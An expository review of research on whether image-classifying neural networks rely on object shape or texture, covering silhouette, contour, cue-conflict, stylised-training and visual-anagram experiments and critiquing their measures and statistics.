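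This study examined the networks' internal representations, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the readout the way the silhouette results do. Its finding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that networks have no access to global shape, because the networks did respond when relations between parts changed, though no more than they did to other changes. A system that compares an image with a stored template point by point would behave like this, since moving a part would reduce the match by about the same amount whether or not the part ended up on the other side of its neighbour.

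Malhotra and colleagues then changed the training so that only the relations between parts distinguished the classes. This didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. The researchers infer that learning to classify objects isn't enough to produce human shape representations, and they suggest that people interpret a relational change as a change to the object in the world. The network results support the first claim, at least for the kinds of networks and training tested, but support the second only indirectly, because people and networks differ in many other ways.

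### Objects drawn in broken lines

An outline can also have gaps while its parts stay in place. *Contour integration* is the joining of separate pieces into one continuous outline, usually using the direction in which each piece points. An observer who does this well should be able to recognise objects from broken outlines.

*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* compares people and networks on objects shown in full colour, as complete contours, and as contours broken into short line segments or directionless spots. Both recognised the full-colour pictures perfectly. With broken contours, people's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, depending on how much of the contour remained, while most networks scored only slightly above chance regardless of the amount.

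Some networks already struggled with the complete contours, so their failure on the broken ones is weak evidence about whether they can join pieces together. The networks that handled complete contours are a better test, and they too did far worse than people on the broken ones. People and some of the networks did better with line segments than with spots, so those networks can make some use of the segments' direction. They may still be relying on local shape, since a line segment, unlike a spot, preserves a bit of the original outline.

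The researchers conclude that recognition is possible without contour integration, so the results don't establish that people succeed by joining up the pieces. The networks may lack some other ability that people use with fragmented pictures.

### Whether the pictures are too unfamiliar

Geirhos and colleagues objected to their own silhouette results on the grounds that such pictures are unlike the photographs the networks learned from. The same objection applies to all these experiments. People have an advantage because they have seen many cartoons, road signs and shadows.

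In 2018, Baker and colleagues tested networks on 40 silhouettes. In black on white, VGG-19 recognised 20 and AlexNet 15. The score was seven when the same silhouettes were white on black, and nine when they were red on white. A red cannon produced the label "fire engine". The outlines were the same in every colour, so a network can recognise a shape in one colour and fail on it in another. When the researchers reduced the silhouettes to outline drawings, the score fell to three.

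This weakens any conclusion from failures on glass figurines, outline drawings, sawtooth edges or broken contours. It weakens the conclusions from the rearranged and flipped silhouettes much less, because the networks kept classifying those correctly. Unfamiliarity should have made the networks worse on these pictures, which look even less like photographs than ordinary silhouettes do.

A narrower objection remains, which is that a network might use the arrangement of parts in photographs but rely on local shape in silhouettes. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out that many earlier tests used only the external contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape. They therefore made 120,000 pictures of three-dimensional models with substituted textures, with and without shading.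 The anagram test is also relevant to the narrower objection, because its pictures aren't silhouettes.

Another way to deal with unfamiliarity is to train the network on pictures like those in the test. This also helps address the separate objection that failing a test doesn't show a lack of capacity.

### Performance and competence

A network may do badly on a test of shape because of the pictures, the available labels or the weights in its readout, even if its internal representation contains the shape. Linguists make a similar distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, and *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar.

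In 2018, Baker and colleagues distinguished three questions: whether trained networks use shape, whether training could make them use it, and what kinds of shape their computations can extract. Their experiments addressed only the first question. Baker, Lu and colleagues took up the second two years later in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*.

Researchers retrained AlexNet to tell circles from squares, using 16,000 outline drawings that varied in size and position. They first retrained only the readout, to test whether the network's existing features already distinguished the shapes, and the error rate was 1.7 per cent. When they retrained every layer, to test whether the network could learn the distinction, the error rate was 1.0 per cent.

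The researchers then showed AlexNet eight figures in which local and overall shape conflicted, such as a square with sides made of small half-circles. It classified only two by overall shape, both circles made of corners. It called every square made of curves a circle. The network gave the same eight answers whether all its layers or only the readout had been retrained.

In the next experiment, they trained the networks on circles and squares made of the same small elements (straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars), so local shape could not distinguish the two classes. AlexNet then classified six of the eight test figures according to their overall shape, and VGG-19 classified four that way. Retraining only AlexNet's readout worked almost as well as retraining the whole network.

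If changing the readout alone can move the answers from two to six, the internal representation from ImageNet training must already have contained information that separated the figures by overall shape, even though the errors in the network's first set of answers didn't reveal it.

But that information might not be the arrangement of the parts. A unit that responds to a large patch of the image can blur a row of small corners into a smooth curve, which is still only a piece of outline. Baker and colleagues tested this by breaking four of the figures into separate fragments, so that no complete circle or square remained. AlexNet gave the same answers with about the same confidence. It also called a circle made of larger corners a square, which fits the idea that its earlier successes came from blurring.

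The fragment test also has a weakness, because AlexNet had to answer "circle" or "square", and a person given the same choice might well call a broken circle a circle. The researchers didn't test people this way. They checked AlexNet's scores before they were converted to probabilities, since these scores can fall for both answers at once, and found no reliable drop. But with only four figures, they could have missed a moderate one.

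Another test used images of randomly oriented lines placed around an invisible circle or square. AlexNet classified 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 59.3 per cent, but these counts give 51 per cent. Its total of 2,378 images looks like a misprint for 2,738. The network was so heavily biased towards "circle" that accuracy is a poor measure of its slight sensitivity to shape. It answered "square" for 59 squares and 19 circles, which suggests that a little information about the overall shape reached the output.

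The researchers also correlated AlexNet's responses to different figures in each layer. In the second layer, a circle made of corners was most similar to an ordinary circle and least similar to a square. But when the researchers compared the large test figures with small circles and squares near the edge of the picture, the correlations followed size and position instead, so the second-layer result isn't good evidence that the network represents overall shape and the readout later ignores it. In most of the later layers, the most similar pair was the circle made of corners and the square made of curves, which share neither their local nor their overall shape. The layers therefore contain something more complicated than either kind of shape, and whole-layer correlations can't identify it.

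Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, tested whether the difficulty extends to relations between separate objects. One task was to say whether two invented shapes were the same. AlexNet scored 54.4 per cent, close to chance, when only its readout was trained. (The abstract gives 82.2 per cent for this condition, which doesn't match the text.) Another task was to say which of two polygons had more sides. When all layers were trained, the networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but were at chance with six to ten. People learned each relation from relatively few examples and applied it to new shapes.

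These results are a better answer to the competence objection than the original silhouettes, because the networks had a chance to learn the relation and still didn't generalise it. But they don't settle what networks in general can learn about objects, because the experiments covered only two architectures with a few training schemes, and comparing the number of sides of two polygons is a different problem from registering that a camel's head is at the end of its neck.

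*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* reports conflicting findings on whether networks use shape. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* argues that these networks can learn spatial relations. It also questions whether people always rely on global shape. People can recognise familiar objects from small patches of an image, and children rely on local features until they begin to recognise objects by their global shape at 18 to 24 months. The people who failed to recognise the rearranged violin were university students, and a one-year-old might have behaved more like VGG-19.

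## Pictures whose shape and texture disagree

Silhouettes and outline drawings test what a network can do with shape alone. An ordinary photograph contains both shape and texture, and they nearly always point to the same class, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The claim that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture comes from this experiment.

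Networks could still classify pictures whose shapes had been thoroughly scrambled. BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, also did surprisingly well on ImageNet. Even a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0 per cent of photographs. These findings didn't fit the view, held by many researchers, that networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. The results of Kubilius and colleagues had seemed to support that view.

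### How style transfer combines two pictures

Style transfer relies on a network that has already learned to classify photographs. Each layer of the network contains many feature detectors, and *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of detector *i* at position *x*. The responses at each position describe the content of a picture. To describe its texture, the method computes a number for every pair of detectors:

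*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₓ *F*ᵢ(*x*) *F*ⱼ(*x*)

If one detector responds to wrinkles and another to grey, their entry in *G* is large when wrinkled patches tend to be grey. The location of those patches doesn't matter, because the sum runs over all positions. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the detectors respond at each position much as they do to the cat, and the image's values of *G* resemble those of the elephant skin.

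However, each response covers a patch of the image, so a corner or short curve that fits inside one patch can remain in *G* and become part of the "texture".

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, three for each of the sixteen categories. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and many of the others showed many objects of the same kind, such as rows of bottles. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. The two categories matched in 80 of these pictures and conflicted in the other 1,200.

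Ten people took the sixteen-category test with these pictures. The instructions asked them to click on the category they saw and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. If *N*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *N*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *N*ₛ / (*N*ₛ + *N*ₜ)

The shape bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

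### Training on stylised images

To find out whether the bias came from the networks' design or their training, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to render every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the surface pattern gives almost no information about the class. They used a different style-transfer algorithm to make the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to one algorithm's quirks.

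A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same network trained on ordinary photographs. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under most kinds of distortion, including several types of noise, but less accurate under blur. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6 per cent, while the ordinary network's accuracy on repainted ones was only 16.4 per cent.

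This is good evidence that the texture bias comes from the training images, because the architecture stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the retrained ResNet-50 had learned configural shape. When trained and tested on repainted pictures, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0 per cent accuracy, but one with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9 per cent. The larger patches evidently still contain a lot of useful local shape, which the retrained ResNet-50 could also have relied on.

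Geirhos and colleagues also described the change as one from a "texture-based representation" to a "shape-based representation". But shape bias measures only a model's answers, so it can't establish that its representation changed in this way.

### What the ratio hides

Suppose a network sees 1,000 pictures and gives 10 answers that match the shape, 10 that match the texture and 980 that match neither. Its shape bias is 10 / 20, or 0.5. Another network that gives 450 shape answers and 450 texture answers has the same shape bias, 450 / 900, even though it does well with both cues and the first network can barely use either. The first score is also noisier, with a standard error of about 0.11 compared with 0.02 for the second.

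The problem also arises with real networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith report the shares of shape and texture answers separately. Their standard ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7 per cent of pictures and the texture in 48.4 per cent, so the ratio excludes the remaining answers, about 40 per cent, which matched neither.

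They also tested a ResNet-50 that had learned to tell which way up a photograph was before they trained new final layers to name ImageNet classes. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 for a network trained on class labels from the start. Nearly all of the difference came from its giving fewer texture answers, 29.8 per cent compared with 48.2. Its share of shape answers was only slightly higher, at 14.2 per cent compared with 13.5.

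Other changes did produce more shape answers. Standard training uses random crops that may contain as little as 8 per cent of a photograph, so much of an object's outline is often missing. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape answers rose from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent and texture answers fell to 23.3 per cent, giving a shape bias of 62.2 per cent. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. In their comparisons, such changes to the training images mattered more than the architecture or the training objective.

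### What the layers contain

In the same paper, Hermann and colleagues examined activity inside the networks, which few papers in this literature do. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet with central crops, and showed them cue-conflict images. They trained two linear classifiers on the activity in a layer, one to identify the shape and the other to identify the texture. Chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

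| Network and layer | Network's own answers: shape | Decoded: shape | Network's own answers: texture | Decoded: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 19.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, last layer before pooling | 16.3% | 66.2% | 41.1% | 80.9% |

AlexNet named the shape in about a fifth of the pictures, although a linear classifier could recover it from the last convolutional layer in more than three quarters. The network therefore represents shape even though it usually doesn't answer by it. For the elephant-skinned cat, this favours the explanation that the shape is present but has little influence on the answer.

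Some of the loss happens before the readout. In AlexNet, shape became harder to decode and texture became easier in the two layers after the convolutional ones. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy dropped when the network averaged each detector's responses over the whole image. That average discards position, much as the sum in *G* does.

The gap between answers and decoding is partly due to the classifiers having been trained on cue-conflict images, which the networks were not. This is probably why decoding was more accurate than the networks' answers for texture too.

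The comparison of shape with texture may also be unfair. In the paper's learning experiments, each split of the 1,200 pictures set aside one object photograph and one texture per class, and the test set held about 483 pictures. To reach that number, a picture must have counted as a test picture if either its object or its texture was new. About three quarters of the test pictures would then show an object photograph that the classifier had already seen in another texture, but only one in six would have a familiar texture. The decoding experiment probably used the same splits, and if so, its shape test was easier than its texture test.

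A second analysis avoids this problem by leaving out pictures that share a source image. For each picture, it finds the five others that produce the most similar activity in the network and takes a vote among them. In the layer just before ResNet-50's readout, the vote favoured the same texture for 60.5 per cent of pictures and the same shape for only 4.3 per cent. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the figures were 12.6 and 10.2 per cent, and most votes went to pictures that shared neither.

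"Texture-based representation" therefore fairly describes the distances between pictures in ResNet-50, but it is wrong if it means that shape information is missing. The decoding results also don't show that the network computes shape in any interesting sense. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, including the early ones, which may not have discarded the outline yet.

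### Removing one kind of feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict pictures themselves. Their main objection is that the stylised "texture" contains pieces of shape. When style transfer gives a boat the texture of chairs, for example, parts of chair outlines come with it, and a network that answers "chair" may be recognising those parts. The texture also covers the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on icons that show each object's silhouette, which might have biased them towards shape.

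They also distinguish preference from reliance. When shape and texture conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they removed one kind of feature at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy.

They used 800 photographs from the usual sixteen categories. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from written category names instead of icons.

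| Observers | 3 by 3 tiles | 6 by 6 tiles | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

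Each figure is the accuracy on the altered pictures divided by the accuracy on the originals. The 6 by 6 shuffle lowered accuracy the most for every observer in the table, including people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture but rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ResNet-50 uses only texture. Shuffling tiles should leave texture roughly unchanged, yet the network lost most of its accuracy. The ranking of local shape above texture is less certain, because the two manipulations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, so a stronger smoothing filter might have changed the ranking.

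Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the tile borders from a shuffled picture on top of the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 fell to 54.0 per cent with the borders alone and to 6.9 per cent with the full shuffle. The borders could therefore account for about half of the damage in that network, but they hardly affected ConvNeXtV2. The finer grid also breaks up the arrangement of the parts more thoroughly than the coarse one, so it disturbs more than local shape.

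The choice of photographs may matter too, because most were those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several good cues, so losing one does little harm. When the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy left after smoothing was only 62 per cent, compared with 24 per cent after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Local shape still came out ahead in 88 per cent of classes, but the 38 per cent loss of accuracy indicates a substantial reliance on texture.

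### Testing shape and texture in separate pictures

In the most thorough critique, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. People got 78 per cent of the shapes right but only 42 per cent of the textures. Agreement between them, measured by a version of kappa for many observers, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In the original experiment, a separate group of ten people was told to ignore the shape and click on the texture. They succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases, according to Hermann and colleagues.

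People can only prefer shape over texture if they can see both, and they apparently couldn't make out the texture in many of these pictures. The human shape bias of 95.9 per cent may therefore overstate how strongly people prefer shape.

Kim and colleagues also object that the test converts a network's 1,000 labels into sixteen categories, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Their networks named the shape in 4 per cent of pictures with all labels and 20 per cent with the restricted set. The restriction seems to affect the shape-bias ratio less, at least in the standard ResNet-50, where it was 0.19 with all labels and 0.22 with the restricted set.

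Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape pictures are white contours on black. For the texture pictures, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People named 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures.

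The score uses the rank *r* of the correct label among all the network's labels:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*

A correct label scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second and 0.01 if ranked hundredth. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network that is good at both no longer looks the same as one that is bad at both.

| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
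|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, trained on blended and altered images | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised and ordinary images, then on ordinary ones | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The six networks rank very differently on shape sensitivity than on shape bias. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. The network trained this way has by far the highest shape bias, but only AlexNet has lower shape sensitivity. The network trained on blended images has the highest shape sensitivity but one of the lowest shape biases.

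In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues called the network in the third row Shape-ResNet and found that it located objects in photographs better than a standard ResNet-50, scoring 75.1 against 70.7. They took this as a benefit of a shape-based representation. Yet its shape bias is almost the same as the standard network's, and the network trained only on stylised images, with a shape bias of 81 per cent, scored just 70.6. Shape bias therefore doesn't track the improvement in object detection. The new shape sensitivity, however, does differ between Shape-ResNet and the standard network.

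Like the earlier silhouettes and drawings, the shape pictures in REFINED-BIAS don't resemble photographs, because they show white contours on black. VGG-19 had recognised far fewer silhouettes in white on black than in black on white, so a low shape sensitivity could reflect trouble with the format. Convolutional networks named 46 per cent of the new shape pictures on average, so they can recognise many objects in this format, but it may suit some training methods better than others.

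The evidence that the new test is more valid is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues decided in advance which training methods ought to increase the preference for shape, then treated results that matched these expectations as evidence for their test. They also expected adversarial training to have no effect, which had not been established. When they repeated the analysis with less distinctive classes, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. The original results may therefore depend on the twenty classes they chose. Like shape bias, the new scores describe only a network's output.

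### The case for the original measure

Flaws in the pictures can't easily explain why two networks answer the same pictures differently. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent on one fixed set of images after a change in its training, and any leaked shape or excess texture was there both times. Comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than absolute scores. A shape bias of 50 per cent, for example, has no special meaning if the shape and texture cues aren't equally strong.

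The comparison with people is less reliable. Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer uses the features of a network trained on ImageNet. It may well therefore produce textures that such networks recognise more easily than people do.

The original definition of texture covers a picture full of bottles, so it already includes the pieces of shape that Burgert and colleagues object to. If a network answers "chair" for the outline of a boat filled with repeated fragments of chairs, we may want to call the cue it used "local shape" instead of "texture". The network has still followed the fragments over the outline, which people don't do. On this reading, the two papers' accounts of the networks' behaviour differ less than their titles suggest.

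The original paper also has controls for the other two criticisms. In one, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, so the background probably explains part of it. As for the icons, people told to go by shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions, and people told to go by texture still leaned towards shape. That fits a real habit of using shape, but every group saw the same icons, so repeating the test with written names would be a better check.

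Neither alternative measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. Removing a feature shows how much worse the network does without it, and separate pictures show how well it recognises each cue alone. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognised texture slightly better than shape in separate pictures, but when the two conflicted, it followed the shape in 74 per cent of its counted answers. The ratio is therefore worth keeping, as long as the shares of shape and texture answers are reported with it. However, it does not distinguish a shape answer based on the curve of a cat's ear from one based on the arrangement of its whole body.

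## Pictures built from the same pieces in different arrangements

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested configural shape separately from local shape in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces in different arrangements. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. They scored 86 models on these pairs, then examined the activity inside some of the models to see whether the high scorers process pictures the way their answers suggest.

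### How a diffusion model makes the pairs

A *diffusion model* generates pictures by removing noise. In training, it receives pictures with random noise added, along with a written description of each, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture of a wolf, it starts from pure noise, predicts which part of it doesn't belong in such a picture, subtracts a little of that part, and repeats.

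Doshi and colleagues ran a publicly available diffusion model, DeepFloyd IF, on two arrangements of the same noisy picture at once. If *z* is the noisy picture, Π moves its sixteen pieces into the second arrangement and Π⁻¹ moves them back, the combined noise prediction at each step is

*ε* = *ε*(*z*, "wolf") + Π⁻¹ *ε*(Π *z*, "elephant")

Subtracting some of this makes the pieces slightly more like a wolf in the first arrangement and slightly more like an elephant in the second. Shuffling the pieces of random noise just gives more random noise, so the diffusion model can treat either arrangement as an ordinary noisy picture. By the end, the same dark curve might be part of the wolf's back and part of the elephant's trunk. (The published formula has the first description in both predictions. This must be a slip, because both arrangements would then become wolves.)

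The descriptions asked for simple black paint on a grey background, so the surface gives little clue to the animal. The nine classes were bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Each ordered combination of two different classes has one pair of pictures, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, or 144 pictures.

### The Configural Shape Score

Suppose a model goes only by which pieces a picture contains. It finds the same pieces in both pictures of a pair, so it gives the same answer twice and can be right at most once. Such a model could still name half of the 144 pictures correctly, so Doshi and colleagues count pairs instead of pictures. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals:

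score = (number of pairs with both pictures named correctly) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing among nine classes gets one picture right with a probability of 1/9 and both pictures in a pair right with a probability of 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. That is less than one pair in 72. A model that ignored the arrangement completely would score zero.

The score depends on how the errors are spread across pairs as well as how many there are. A model that correctly names 100 of the 144 pictures makes 44 errors. If each error is in a different pair, the model gets both pictures right in 28 of the 72 pairs and scores 39 per cent. If the errors come two to a pair, it gets 50 pairs right and scores 69 per cent.

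Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a model gives less weight to texture, since the two pictures have the same texture. However, the models didn't see exactly the same pieces in both pictures. The researchers cropped each picture from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224, which removes a quarter of each piece along an edge and 44 per cent of each corner piece but leaves the four central pieces intact. A piece that is cropped in the corner of the wolf may therefore be whole in the middle of the elephant. The researchers also mention rotating the pieces, although their formal definition includes only moving them. Either difference could give a small clue to a model that ignores the arrangement.

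People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of noise, and then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues say that the best models approach the human score, but that score is only a rough benchmark. They call the experiment small-scale, show the human score only as a line on a graph without giving its value, and don't report the number of participants. People also saw each picture for nearly four times as long as in the sixteen-category test, which gives feedback in the brain more time to contribute.

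### The models' scores

Most of the high scorers were *vision transformers* (ViTs). A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of small patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using information from the others. These patches are much smaller than the sixteen pieces of an anagram. In a name like ViT-B/16, B indicates the model's size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

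| Model | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | Not stated | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with class labels | Not stated | 12 | 16.7% |
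| BagNet-33 | Images with class labels | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
| BagNet-17 | Images with class labels | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | Images with class labels | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |

(The pair counts follow from the published percentages.)

SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP named more than three times as many pairs. The gap of 54 percentage points is too large to be chance, because with 72 pairs each score has a standard error of about five points. Doshi and colleagues also retested all 86 models on 1,440 new pairs, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

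The readouts differed, however. SigLIP compared each picture with written descriptions of the categories, while the other models in the table used classifiers with 1,000 labels. The researchers took the highest-scoring label within each of the nine classes, instead of summing or averaging. "Tiger" covers eight labels, including lion and leopard, while "elephant" covers only three, so "tiger" has more chances to win. Some of SigLIP's lead could come from avoiding this step. But EVA-CLIP reached the same score with an ordinary classifier, so the readout probably isn't the main reason for the gap. (The high scorers also differ from the ordinary ViT-B/16 in both training data and training objective, and these scores can't separate the two.)

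A low score could also mean that a model doesn't recognise animals in black paint. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can name single anagram pictures. The painting style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, though the researchers don't report how many single pictures each model named.

### BagNets as a control

For most models, researchers have to infer from the answers how much of a picture the model takes into account at once, but the architecture of BagNets sets a known limit. No unit in BagNet-33 can respond to more than a 33 by 33 pixel window, and the network adds up the evidence from all the windows regardless of where they are. BagNets should therefore score near chance on a valid test of arrangement, as they do on this one.

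BagNets also address a specific worry about the anagrams. Moving the pieces creates new local shapes where they meet, and a model might recognise an elephant from a few of these without using the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking". Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so about three quarters of the possible 33-pixel windows cross at least one border. BagNet-33 had ample access to the borders and still named only four pairs. (Guessing would do this well only about once in 80 attempts, so the borders may help a little.)

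But this control only rules out clues that fit inside 33 pixels. A trunk or an ear that spans two pieces could be 80 pixels long, too large for a BagNet but still only one part of the elephant. A model could name both animals from a few distinctive parts of this size without representing how the head, body and legs fit together. eLife's reviewers raised a similar concern about leftover "mid-level configural cues" in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, a study of people looking at anagrams that look like something different when turned. Testing the models on small groups of adjoining pieces would help establish how much of the animal they need to recognize it.

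### Training that raises shape bias but not this score

Across the 86 models, the Configural Shape Score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version of shape bias. With *N*ₛ shape answers, *N*ₜ texture answers and *N* pictures in all, the corrected value is

√(*N*ₛ / (*N*ₛ + *N*ₜ)) × √(*N*ₛ / *N*)

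The second factor penalises models that rarely name the shape. Of the two hypothetical networks that tied at 0.5 on the original ratio, the one with 10 shape answers in 1,000 now scores 0.07, and the one with 450 scores 0.47.

Three training methods raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and *top-k sparsity*, which passes on only the strongest responses in each layer. In adversarial training, shape bias rose with the size of the pixel changes that the networks learned to withstand.

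The result for stylised training makes it more likely that the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs relies on local shape. Doshi and colleagues found supporting evidence when they traced a stylised ResNet-50's answers back to the pixels that influenced them most, which were often in small fragments rather than spread over the object. They also found that removing the texture from the background of cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did, even though those networks had learned nothing new about shape.

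An earlier study, *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Models known for their shape bias did poorly when they had to detect disrupted global structure.

The evidence on top-k sparsity is less consistent. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) measured how sensitive models are to changes in a picture's spatial relations when its local textures stay the same. Further training on image classification made a model much less sensitive, and top-k sparsity restored the lost sensitivity. The conflicting results could both be right, because a model can register that an arrangement has changed without being able to name the new object, and restoring an ability that further training suppressed may be easier than creating it in AlexNet or VGG-16.

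The Configural Shape Score also predicted other measures better than shape bias did. It correlated at 0.81 with robustness to noise and at 0.76 with reliance on the object over the background, compared with 0.62 and 0.32 for shape bias. But many of the 86 models are variants of one another, including ten adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, so there are fewer independent cases than the statistical test assumes. Larger models with more training data may also simply do better at everything.

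### Restricting attention to near or distant patches

The high scores suggest that some models combine information from distant parts of a picture. Doshi and colleagues tested this by interfering with the models directly.

In a standard vision transformer, patches exchange information only through *attention*. The model is a series of *blocks*, and in each one, every patch's list of numbers is updated with a weighted average of the other patches' lists. Setting the weights between two patches to zero stops them from influencing each other in that block. An extra list, the *class token*, collects information from all the patches for the readout.

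The researchers did this in one block at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, and in the other, only to patches farther away. The class token could always attend to everything.

In DINOv2-B/14, restricting attention to nearby patches in a middle block sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score and substantially changed the class token. The same restriction had less effect in early and late blocks, and restricting attention to distant patches had little or no effect in any block. The class token could still attend to the whole picture, so the damage must come from distant patches no longer influencing one another. In the ordinary ViT-B/16, restricting attention to nearby patches did less damage.

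Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient for the score. They suggest that early blocks process patches locally, middle blocks reinterpret them based on the rest of the picture, and late blocks combine the results.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal processing and observed the effect on the answers. But the two conditions also differ in how much they remove. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into 256 patches. Away from the edges, there are only 13 patches within two steps of any patch, including the patch itself. The near-only condition therefore removes 243 patches and the distant-only condition removes 13. A fair control would let each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random across the picture, but Doshi and colleagues don't report one. The smaller effect in ViT-B/16 helps a little,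 since it suggests that removing most of the patches isn't always so harmful. (Its score had less room to fall, but its class token also changed less.)

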